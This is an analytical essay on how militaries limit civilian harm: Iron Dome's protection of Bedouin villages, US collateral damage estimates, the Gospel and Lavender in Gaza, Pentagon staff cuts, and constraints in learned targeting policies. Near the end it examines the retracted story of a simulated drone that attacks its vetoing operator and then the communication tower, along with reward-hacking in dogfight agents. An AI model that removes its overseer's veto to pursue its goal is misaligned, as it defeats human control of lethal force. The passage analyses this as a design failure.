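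A village can go undefended because no battery can reach the rocket, or because one can but the map marks the village as open. The army's answer covered both reasons, describing an order of priority for placing batteries and a label for the village. That August, a senior officer told Haaretz that the army protected "every gathering of people we know of", but not every Bedouin encampment. By that account, protection depends on what the army has on record.

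On 19 July a rocket killed Ouda al-Waj, a 32-year-old security guard, at his home near Dimona, and seriously wounded his three-month-old daughter. Amnesty International places the house in Qasr al-Sir, a village of about 6,000 people that the state recognised in 1999. The Negev Coexistence Forum, a local rights group that had joined a court case over the villages, describes the place as an unrecognised village called Jarba in *Supreme Court Denied Urgent Petition for Immediate Protection for Bedouin Villages* (2014). If Amnesty is right, recognition had not brought the village working sirens or shelters. Neither account establishes what value the house had on the map or whether a battery could have reached the rocket, so it isn't clear whether the map had anything to do with his death.

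### What the High Court knew

Residents and rights groups had petitioned Israel's High Court on 16 July for mobile shelters and alarms. At the hearing the next day, state officials called protection of the villages a low priority, said that few rockets fell there, and insisted that residents could best protect themselves by lying on the ground. They refused to say whether Iron Dome covered the villages, according to *Providing Protection for Bedouin Villages in the Negev is Not a Priority* (2014), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), whose lawyers argued the case.

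On 20 July the court declined to order shelters during the fighting. The judges noted that they had no data on how Iron Dome operated, but they still believed that practical considerations governed its use, with "no weight given to the appearance or absence of any settlements on different maps" (translation from ACRI, 2014). The Negev Coexistence Forum's translation is worded differently but has the same meaning.

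That belief is hard to reconcile with what the army had told Haaretz a few days earlier. Both could be true if the army marked open areas using its own knowledge of where people lived rather than planning maps, but then it is hard to explain why it marked Awajan as open. Either way, the judgment is poor evidence about Iron Dome, because the judges were making an assumption about a system that nobody had described to them.

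According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*, the state argued that rocket fire at the villages was negligible and that concrete shelters, at about 50,000 shekels each, were outside the priorities of the Home Front Command, the army branch responsible for civil defence. The Justice Ministry later added that many areas experts considered more vulnerable were also undefended.

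This is a serious argument about where to put shelters and batteries, which cannot be everywhere, but a much weaker reason for holding fire. Once radar has found a rocket heading for a village, the number of rockets that landed there in earlier years does not affect what this one will do.

### Official assurances since 2015

A year later the official position had changed. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state* (2015) reported the Justice Ministry as saying that the state had added the villages to the area Iron Dome protects. But according to ACRI's *Ensure Protection of the Unrecognized Villages in the Negev* (2022), the Home Front Command committed after the petition only to consider an Iron Dome system that also protected the scattered population "if necessary". ACRI maintained that the villages were still open areas on the maps and that missiles had landed in them without being intercepted.

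During fighting in May 2021, several organisations asked the defence minister, Benny Gantz, to define the unrecognised villages as populated areas in Iron Dome. The next month he told parliament, in reply to a question, that the system covered every "continuous cluster of buildings", including in those villages. Negev Coexistence Forum's *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023) reports this exchange and adds that by November 2023 official spokesmen said the protected area included the whole region of the villages. Gantz's phrase is narrower, because it could leave out a family whose few buildings stand apart. He also gave no figure for how close together buildings have to be.

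Rockets killed seven Bedouin residents of the Negev in October 2023, six of them children. The Negev Coexistence Forum argues that this was a very high number relative to the Bedouin share of the population, though it notes that no authoritative list of civilian deaths yet existed. The deaths are not good evidence that Iron Dome was ignoring unrecognised villages, because the forum places them in al-Bat and Ar'arah, which it lists as recognised settlements. The lack of shelters, the size of the barrages or failed interceptions could each explain the deaths without any error in the map of protected areas.

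Evidence from the 2026 war with Iran does not settle the question. In March, the Negev Coexistence Forum's *Civil Defense Infrastructure Disparities in Bedouin Communities in the Negev* (2026) stated that interception systems "often" classify the village areas as open, but cited no source. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected* found that the army had given no clear answer when asked directly about unrecognised villages, and the magazine got no reply to its own question. Nati Yefet, a spokesman for the villages' regional council, said that interceptions did happen, but that residents saw serious efforts only around the Nevatim airbase and the city of Beersheba.

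Residents watching the sky can't tell which place an interceptor was protecting. A spokesman for the villages and the officials who say that the region has cover both have an interest in the answer, and the officials have not published the map. There is good evidence that the army called one inhabited village an open area in 2014 and gave small settlements a lower priority. Officials may have corrected the label since then, but the public assurances don't address whether they also raised the priority.

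### What should a place be worth?

Suppose the map is complete and the army only has to choose the values. Population density is an obvious starting point, because a rocket that lands in a crowded street will hit more people than one that lands among scattered houses. If each value is the number of deaths expected from a hit, the formula gives every life the same weight, but it doesn't give every person the same chance of protection.

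Suppose threat A is heading for a town, where it would kill 10 people on average, and threat B for a village, where it would kill 0.8. Firing all three interceptors at A leaves 1.07 expected deaths in total, while firing two at A and one at B leaves 1.14. The first plan saves slightly more lives on average, but the second cuts the village's expected deaths from 0.8 to 0.24 while raising the town's from 0.27 to 0.9.

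There is a case for either plan. In July 2015, in a later hearing of the villages' petition, the High Court said the state had a duty to distribute resources equally among the population, and either plan could be said to do that. In a single raid, I expect most people would choose the lower total.

 Over a long war, though, the same village would go undefended in every raid, and a total for one raid doesn't register that.

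Density is also a poor guide to how well people can shelter. If a reinforced room cuts a person's chance of dying in a hit by 90 percent, 100 people with such rooms face the same expected number of deaths as 10 people without them, but a map based on density alone would value the first group ten times as highly. The difference in shelter is extreme in the Negev. The government paper on the 2014 war put the share of Israelis without ready access to a shelter at about 27 percent, while the Negev Coexistence Forum counted no protected spaces in the homes of unrecognised villages on the morning of 7 October 2023.

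Warnings follow a similar pattern. In 2014 the army's 204 siren zones all covered either residential areas or the surroundings of strategic sites, according to Amnesty International. A village that the army classed as open could therefore get neither a siren nor an interceptor, and its residents weren't allowed to build shelters. An interceptor is most valuable to people who have no other protection, so a consistent estimate of expected deaths would raise the village's value rather than lower it.

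Infrastructure is harder to place on the same scale. There are good reasons to give some sites high values, since losing a power station can endanger hospital patients many miles away and losing an airbase can weaken everyone's defence. But the army's 2014 statement, which listed strategic sites "firstly" and "then" population density, could mean either that these sites carry more weight, which enough homes could exceed, or that they always come first, however many homes are at risk. A casualty threshold for air strikes at least sets the number of casualties a force will accept, and Israel has published no comparable number for the places it defends.

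### Debris from successful interceptions

The assignment formula leaves out falling debris, which *The Threat to Israel's Civilian Population and Israel's Civil Defence Measures* acknowledges "can still cause great harm".

The only Israeli hurt in Iran's attack of April 2024 was Amina al-Hassouni, a seven-year-old girl from the unrecognised village of al-Fura. An interceptor struck her home and seriously wounded her, according to *'We're waiting for death'* (Solomon, 2024). On 24 March 2026, a large fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile fell through the roof of a house in al-Sara, another unrecognised village, and broke a doctor's leg in two places. Neither case shows that a battery was defending either village, since debris can come from an interception meant to protect somewhere else.

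A designer can add debris to the objective. If an interceptor hits with probability p, and the falling pieces then cause an expected loss D, the expected loss from a threat of value V after one shot is

$$pD + (1-p)V$$

Firing is better than holding fire whenever D, the damage from debris, is smaller than V, the value of the place under attack. For a rocket heading for a place worth 4, with a 0.7 chance of interception (p) and D at 1, one shot reduces the expected loss from 4 to 1.9. The calculation needs a map of the places under the interception as well as the places under attack. If a village is valued at zero, the software lets rockets fall on it and counts no loss when debris lands there. Public sources don't show whether Israeli systems include a term for debris damage.

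### Saving interceptors, and the strikes on Arad and Dimona

Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air and missile defence, told Kershner in *Israel's missile defence system under scrutiny after Iranian attack* that in intercepting "we also have to think of the next day's battle". The simplest way to include later attacks in the calculation is to assign each interceptor a value equal to the loss it would be expected to prevent later, and to fire only when a shot is worth more than that.

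If keeping an interceptor for later is valued at 1 expected death prevented, the battery in the original example still fires all three, because the shots are worth 7, 2.8 and 2.1. If B is instead heading for the village with 0.8 expected deaths, a shot at B is worth only 0.56. The battery then fires twice at A and keeps the third interceptor, so B hits the village even though an interceptor was available. Saving interceptors first removes protection from the places with the lowest values. Kershner reports that towards the end of the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, officials said Israel had to conserve interceptors and gave priority to densely populated areas and strategic infrastructure.

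On 21 March 2026 two Iranian ballistic missiles hit residential districts of Dimona and Arad, about three hours apart. They wounded about 175 people, at least 10 seriously. Nobody died, and local officials said many residents of the wrecked buildings had reached shelters. Dimona lies eight miles from Israel's main nuclear research site, one of the best-defended places in the country. The army tried to intercept both missiles, so it had not held fire in the belief that they would land in open areas.

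Scarcity affected the choice of interceptor. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* reports that the defenders used David's Sling, a medium-range system recently upgraded to intercept ballistic missiles, rather than Arrow 3, which intercepts them above the atmosphere. A David's Sling interceptor costs about 1 million shekels and an Arrow 3 a little over 2 million, but officials told Ynet that the decision depended more on available reserves than on money. The air force commander sets the policy for such choices, based partly on stockpiles and the availability of batteries.

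That doesn't show that scarcity caused the hits. The air force denied any systemic failure and said David's Sling had stopped the same family of missile before. The army's chief spokesman said the two failures were unconnected, and the army denied it was running out of interceptors. Haddad Chmelnik also doubted reports of a shortage, though she told Globes that interceptors are scarce by definition and that the air force has to manage their use. None of these sources blamed software for the hits.

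The choice also affects people far from the target. Debris from an interception above the atmosphere mostly burns up on the way down, while a lower interception scatters fragments or small bombs over the ground. Security officials who spoke to Ynet criticised the wider use of David's Sling for this reason, and one complained that the resulting damage was "hardly being counted at all". He wanted many more Arrow 3 interceptors, but interceptors arrive two or three years after they are ordered.

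## How do armed forces set limits on civilian harm in strikes?

Armed forces limit civilian harm in strikes through procedures that do not require machine learning. An attacking force keeps a record of civilian places to spare, which the US military calls a no-strike list. If a proposed strike could hurt civilians nearby, staff forecast the harm in a collateral damage estimate. If the forecast is above a set number, called the casualty threshold, someone more senior makes the decision.

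The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, sets out the procedure in detail. Newer editions have replaced it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2026) syllabus for the course that qualifies analysts cites an edition dated 31 July 2024, and the trade newspaper Defense Daily describes an edition issued between the two as classified. The 2015 text is still a good guide to how the method works, though some details have probably changed.

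### No-strike lists

Every US no-strike list includes hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, refugee camps, waterworks, dams, nuclear power plants and embassies. Each regional command, such as US Central Command, keeps the list for its own area. Allies, other government departments and outside groups can nominate places, and an analyst verifies each nomination. Each entry records what the place is for and where it is, and ideally its outline, the number of people there and their working hours.

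The location of a protected site has to be as accurate as a target's, because planners' software uses it to work out what a bomb might damage. If an analyst plots a clinic one street away from its real position, the software treats the wrong building as the clinic.

Making a no-strike list complete is harder. When a command has no target list or zone of interest to guide the search, analysts start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, other cities in order of size, and finally places with fewer than 20,000 people. A clinic in a small town may therefore be missing because analysts haven't reached it yet. The omission doesn't make the clinic a lawful target, since attackers must still verify that a building is a military objective, but it means the list won't warn them that the clinic is there.

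Before a strike, the imagery used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver. This age limit doesn't apply to the no-strike database, so planners can have recent imagery while relying on a database entry that is old and wrong.

A place can also lose its protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, the regional commander may approve an attack on it. A hospital keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the people there have ignored it. Commands keep a separate list of restricted targets, which are lawful to attack but only by certain means or with special approval.

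### The steps of a collateral damage estimate

The method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, do less damage and still achieve the aim? How many civilian casualties would the strike still cause? Would they be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and must the decision go to a higher command?

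Analysts work through up to five levels of increasing detail: initial analysis, general analysis for precision-guided munitions, weaponeering (matching a munition to a target), refined analysis and casualty analysis. Reference tables list an effects radius for each weapon, which defines a hazard area around the aim point. If a protected object lies inside that area, analysts look for a way to keep the effects away from it. If no protected object remains inside, they rate the target "low"; otherwise, they move to the next level.

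Only the fifth level counts people. In outline, the calculation is

$$C=\sum_b A_b\,\rho_b\,f_b$$

where A_b is the affected floor area of building b, ρ_b is the number of people expected per square metre at that time of day, and f_b is the share of them expected to become casualties.

Suppose a bomb dropped on the truck parked beside a row of houses would reach four houses of 200 square metres each, the tables list three people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, and f is 0.5. The estimate is 12 casualties at night and 4 by day. A smaller bomb that reached only one house would reduce the night estimate to 3. If the casualty threshold is five, only a night strike with the larger bomb needs higher approval.

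Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population tables. Analysts replace a table's figure when they have better information about who uses a building. If they see tents and know nothing about the occupants, they use the value for poor rural housing.

Estimates of civilian casualties depend as much on who is counted as on the arithmetic. Civilians inside a building with both military and civilian uses are counted, as are human shields whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there and people whose status is unknown. The US military doesn't count people who choose to shield a target, because it regards them as taking part in hostilities, though that legal position is contested.

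The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result a conservative picture of the risk but warn commanders not to mistake it for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Analysts must tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the damage.

### Casualty thresholds and higher approval

The president or the defence secretary can set the civilian casualty threshold in the orders for an operation. If neither does, the regional commander may set one. A target with a casualty estimate above the threshold is considered "sensitive" and goes through a special review. A target can also be sensitive because of the political consequences of striking it, even when the casualty estimate is low.

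Under the 2015 rules, the threshold determines who decides on a strike but doesn't forbid it. The orders for each operation set both the number and the ranks that may approve a higher one, so neither is fixed across the US military. Defense Daily reports that Lloyd Austin, the former defence secretary, was known for giving field commanders flexibility when a threshold stood in the way of an air strike they wanted.

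The method doesn't limit self-defence, including when troops are already in a firefight, and commanders shouldn't use it as their sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French forces' doctrine centre, similarly presents the estimate as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

The Pentagon reportedly removed the casualty threshold from its general doctrine in 2018. The classified orders for a particular operation could still set one.

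### What an estimate leaves out

The population tables describe how many people a type of building usually holds, but war changes that. When families flee one district and crowd into another, the same table's figures can be too high for the first and too low for the second. People on the move, such as those in a bus on the road beside the truck, are even harder to count. For canals, which local people visit only briefly, the instruction leaves the population figure to the commander's discretion and current intelligence.

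The estimate also assumes that the target has been correctly identified, because positive identification is mainly other people's responsibility. If the truck turns out to belong to a farmer, the strike kills a civilian driver whom the estimate did not count, and there is no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm. The figure of 4 casualties would then badly understate what was wrong with the strike, even if it was exactly right for the houses.

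A weapon's effects radius does not account for secondary explosions. In 2015, an air strike for which the Netherlands later admitted responsibility hit a car-bomb factory in Iraq and set off a nearby munitions depot. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians and wounded hundreds, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. Even with good tables for the bomb, planners can foresee such a toll only if they know what is stored near the target.

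The largest gap in casualty estimates is later deaths from lost services. If a strike on an electricity substation kills nobody at the time but cuts power to a hospital for two weeks, the patients who die as a result are outside the hazard area and may die long after the file on the strike is closed. US agencies are responsible for forecasting casualties from a burst dam or a toxic plume, and those figures can enter the estimate. The 2015 instruction does not make any agency responsible for forecasting deaths when a hospital loses electricity or a city loses clean water.

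Estimates of civilian harm can be too high or too low. Defense Daily quotes an argument that the military should recalibrate the model in either case, because systematic overestimates lead commanders to reject strikes needlessly and systematic underestimates lead them to approve strikes on false terms. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method by analyzing past strikes, though such analysis depends on finding out who died.

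### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza is the best-known case in which machine-generated targets and casualty thresholds were reportedly used together. One program, the Gospel, analyzes surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment as targets to a human analyst. Another, Lavender, produces a list of people.

Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that its analysts found about 50 targets a year in Gaza before it used the Gospel. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the system generated 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. By early November 2023 the military said that the division using the Gospel had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war. It did not say how many came from the software.

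The data the Gospel uses is not public. In its review of the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the system had examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. This is a serious fault in training data, because a classifier trained on few examples of harmless buildings with suspicious features has little basis for rejecting one as a target. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected the fault.

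Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His investigation appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

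The military reportedly approved the list for wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it had no real link to either group. Public accounts don't explain how the military drew the sample or decided who counted as a militant, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from approving the targets. Another defended relying on the software for low-ranking men, saying there wasn't enough time in wartime to investigate each one thoroughly.

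The reported casualty thresholds depended on the target's rank. Officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. They also said the military often struck junior militants at home with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, because it didn't want to use scarce precision weapons on them.

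According to The Guardian, each target file for a private home included an estimate of how many civilians a strike was likely to kill. A senior Israeli military source told the newspaper that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. He called the measurement very accurate.

Abraham's sources described a cruder method for many homes. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. It counted a house with ten prewar residents in a half-empty neighbourhood as holding five. But families tend to leave together. If half the houses still hold ten people and the rest are empty, the average is five, but the estimate is wrong for every house. A threshold of five would permit a strike on any of them, including those that still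 hold ten people.

The Israeli military rejected much of this, calling some claims baseless and saying others misunderstood its directives and international law. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

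Both accounts describe a database that links people to armed groups and an analyst who is involved before a strike, but they differ on what the analysts did. The military's reply mostly concerns what its directives require, which doesn't establish whether people followed them. The officers described what happened in practice, under pressure to produce targets. However, they are anonymous, and no outside body has published the internal records that would show how typical their experience was. Their testimony is good evidence that some analysts worked this way, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

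### Can a number express proportionality?

The legal rule compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage and sets no numerical limit, whereas a threshold is based only on the harm. With a limit of five civilian deaths, a commander could approve a strike on an unimportant supply truck even if it was expected to kill four civilians, which may well be excessive. A strike on a launcher about to fire at a crowded town, if expected to kill six, would have to wait for a more senior commander's decision, although it may be lawful. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't establish that a strike is proportionate.

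Setting thresholds by the target's rank, as Israel reportedly did, accounts for military advantage only roughly. A junior militant has the same rank, and so the same threshold, whether he is preparing to fire a rocket or asleep at home. Under the law, the advantage of an attack depends on the circumstances at the time, which a table drawn up in advance can't include.

People can also treat a threshold as an allowance. Suppose the limit is 15 and the estimate for a house is 12. The legal duty to take precautions still applies, so the commander should ask whether waiting until morning would bring the estimate down to 3. An officer with dozens of targets to review has a reason to skip that question, because 12 is already under the limit. Analysts may feel pressure to bring an estimate of 16 down to 14 by choosing a more convenient assumption.

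The limit also applies to one strike at a time, and so does nothing about the number of strikes.

| Strikes a day | Expected deaths per strike | Within a limit of five? | Expected deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | Yes | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | Yes | 200 |
| 100 | 0.4 | Yes | 40 |

From the top row to the middle row, harm per strike halves but the daily toll rises fivefold. If software multiplies the number of strikes by ten, harm per strike has to fall by 90% to keep the total the same. An officer who checks only the threshold would not notice a rise in the total, because every strike complies.

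Additional Protocol I sets no limit on the total civilian harm from a campaign, which can involve many separate attacks over months. When the United Kingdom and several other states ratified the protocol, they declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack considered as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. On that reading, civilian harm should also be added up across the whole attack, but this doesn't clearly extend to a campaign.

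There is still a good case for numerical thresholds. Without one, two commanders can reach opposite decisions about the same target in the same house, and a reviewer has no way to show that either departed from policy. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that thresholds are a "forcing mechanism" that makes a force discuss, before it enters a theatre of war, which civilian casualties it would accept. Her point has weight because she was directing Human Rights Watch's Washington office when she made it and had no obvious interest in defending the Pentagon's methods.

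Recording casualty estimates also helps reviewers detect abuse. If a unit's estimates cluster just below the threshold, with very few just above, reviewers have a reason to ask whether analysts have been lowering them. If the forecasts for a month add up to 200 deaths and later investigation finds 600, the method needs correcting. Reviewers can't make either check when a commander relies on judgment and records no estimate.

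A threshold is therefore better used to trigger a closer review than to give standing permission, which decides proportionality before anyone has considered the individual strike. The US rules of 2015 were closer to requiring review, at least on paper, since the commander still had to judge each strike below the threshold. If the officers' account is right, Israel's thresholds for junior militants in late 2023 came close to standing permission. Adding a limit on expected deaths per day or per week to the limit for each strike would make the total visible, although it could also come to be treated as an allowance.

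### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Reviewing strikes requires records and staff, and the United States has lost much of both since early 2025. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. Under the plan, the Pentagon placed advisers in the regional commands, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training, and funded a database of civilian harm. The advisers sometimes argued against proposed strikes.

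According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. Some of the delay predated the current administration. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't assign lead offices until December 2024.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but by then the steering committee had stopped meeting, funding for the database had ended, and many staff had left or moved to other work. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the plan's final year ended in September 2025.

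ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to around two dozen, some of them part-time. Hegseth had asked the regional and other top commanders to choose between a 65 percent cut, a small office in Washington and abolition. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its 16 staff and said it needed at least nine to function, but it had only one when the war with Iran began. It argued in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, so the commanders were defending the programme on military as well as humanitarian grounds.

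The policy is still formally in force. A Department of Defense instruction of December 2023 sets out how to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and federal law requires both such a policy and the protection centre. The department's Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

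Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the centre. At a hearing a year later, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that the Army was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm, which is hard to reconcile with its request for repeal. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

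In the week of the inspector general's report, the US commander of the Iran war told questioners that the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept notes that the lost database could have helped to verify them. Without that work, nobody can compare the civilian harm estimated before a strike with the actual harm, which greatly weakens the argument that numbers make decisions reviewable.

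In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers. Commanders supported the idea, but ProPublica reported only that a partial revival could come soon. The United States also missed a Brussels meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it founded with the Netherlands in 2023. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it factors civilian protection into every phase of planning.

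Software now does some of the work of limiting civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, drawing on The Intercept's reporting, adds that the civilian protection centre shrank from 40 staff to nine. It also quotes a defence official as saying that the Maven Smart System gives civilians a "better layer of protection". Maven can show no-strike zones to more planners, but people must still enter the right ones, and many of the advisers who studied civilian life in combat zones have left.

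## Can limits on civilian harm be built into a learned policy?

Engineers can build limits on civilian harm into a learned policy in several ways, some of which come with firm guarantees about the harm the software estimates. None of these methods accounts for people who are missing from the data. Casualty thresholds have the same weakness, but an officer who sees an estimate of zero can question it.

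### A price for each expected death

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r = V - \lambda \hat{H}$$

A strike scores V − λĤ, where V is the value of destroying the target, Ĥ is the estimated number of civilian deaths, and λ is the penalty for each one. Suppose V is 8 and λ is 2. If the estimate is one death, a strike scores 6 and holding fire scores 0, so the policy strikes. If the true expected number of deaths is five, the correct score is −2 and the policy should have held fire.

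With these numbers, the policy rejects any strike estimated to cause more than four deaths. But it has no fixed ceiling, because the number of deaths it allows rises with the target's value. For a target valued at 100, an estimate of 49 deaths still gives a positive score.

The penalty also has meaning only relative to the scale of the target values. If someone doubles every target value without changing λ or anything else in the civilian term, the policy will accept twice as many deaths per target.

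None of the weapon-assignment studies described earlier penalized a policy for civilian deaths. In simulated air combat, however, designers have used penalties to control how an aircraft flew.

### Learned pilots in DARPA's air-combat trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. Falco, which the small Maryland company Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, won the contest and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits Falco's "aggressive and precise maneuvers". The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* puts Falco's record against the other programs at 213 kills and 16 losses.

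In the simulation, an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, without firing a simulated gun. US Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, but the simulation included neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the absence of these rules helped Falco, because Banger had trained under them for years and kept the habits.

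The simulation did enforce a minimum altitude, and an aircraft that flew below it lost the fight. Heron's early versions broke this limit in almost half of defensive situations. The company worked to fix this, and when Banger took the last fight down to the minimum altitude, Falco stayed above it. Falco therefore learned the limit it lost fights for breaking, while ignoring those that carried no penalty.

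Banger didn't regard the close, head-on attacks as a malfunction. He told Aviation Week that in real combat he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot. Whether such behaviour is a fault depends on what people wanted, which the score only partly reflected.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) sets out the whole reward function of Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second in the trials. The minimum altitude was 1,000 feet, but the penalty for flying low began at around 1,300 feet, which gave the policy a reason to keep a margin. Another penalty discouraged flying too close to the opponent, but only to stop the aircraft from overshooting during a chase. Two of the program's three component policies had no reward term for their position relative to the opponent's tail, and they learned to attack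 from every side, including head on.

A fourth network switched between these three policies. All three had learned to avoid the ground, but Pope and colleagues also gave the switching network an altitude penalty, because a risky sequence of switches could still bring the aircraft too low. Similarly, the combined choices of a targeting system could exceed a limit on harm even if the component that chooses targets and the one that chooses weapons each stay within it.

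The trials involved one opponent, perfect information about its position, and no other aircraft, so they can't show how a learned policy would behave near an airliner.

### The drone that attacked its operator

A more famous example of a bad objective is a story about a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had orders to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision to strike. According to the organisers' summary, quoted in Willison (2023), training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred option, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Hamilton said the trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower instead.

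After the story spread widely, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, published a correction on 2 June. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, reports that Hamilton said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running such a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no further details about the thought experiment's origin. The story is therefore not evidence about any real system.

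Hamilton maintained that people could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment, but its plausibility depends on how the designers set up the scoring. Suppose the system earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and loses 30 for killing the operator, who is going to veto four of the strikes. Killing the operator then gains it 40 points and deducts 30, for a net gain of 10. A penalty of 50 would remove this incentive, but it wouldn't protect the tower, because the scoring included no penalty for destroying it.

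The attack on the tower also makes sense only if the drone is allowed to fire when it receives no signal. If it needed a "go" before every shot, cutting the link would leave it unable to fire. Making the weapon physically unable to release without a positive signal is a better safeguard than adding penalties one at a time, because designers don't have to predict what the drone would attack next.

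### A limit on average harm

Engineers can also set a limit instead of a price. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the policy observes a state and acts, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost with its own limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t V_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat{H}_t\Big] \le d$$

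Here π is the policy, E is the average over many simulated campaigns, and d is the limit on expected civilian deaths per campaign. Engineers choose d, and a common training method finds a penalty λ that keeps average harm within that limit by raising λ whenever average harm is above d and lowering it when harm is below d.

Unlike a casualty threshold for single strikes, this limit covers total deaths, but it controls only their average. Suppose a force can deal with a launcher in one of three ways each day, and the limit is two expected deaths a day.

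| Option | Value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 10 | 4 |
| Small bomb | 6 | 2 |
| Jam the launcher's radio | 4 | 0 |

Using the small bomb every day meets the limit and earns 6. Tossing a coin each day to choose between the large bomb and jamming also averages two deaths but earns 7, so it is the best policy under the constraint. On half the days, this policy uses the large bomb, which is expected to kill four people, when the small bomb would be expected to kill two.

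*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that international humanitarian law requires *each* attack to satisfy the rule of proportionality. A campaign can stay within a limit on total civilian harm and still include unlawful attacks, so such a limit can only supplement a check on each attack.

Most published tests of the method use simulated robots that must reach a goal without touching hazards. Even in these tests, the limit holds only approximately, because training a neural network seldom finds the exact optimum. An average measured in a simulator may also change outside it.

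### Rare strikes that kill many people

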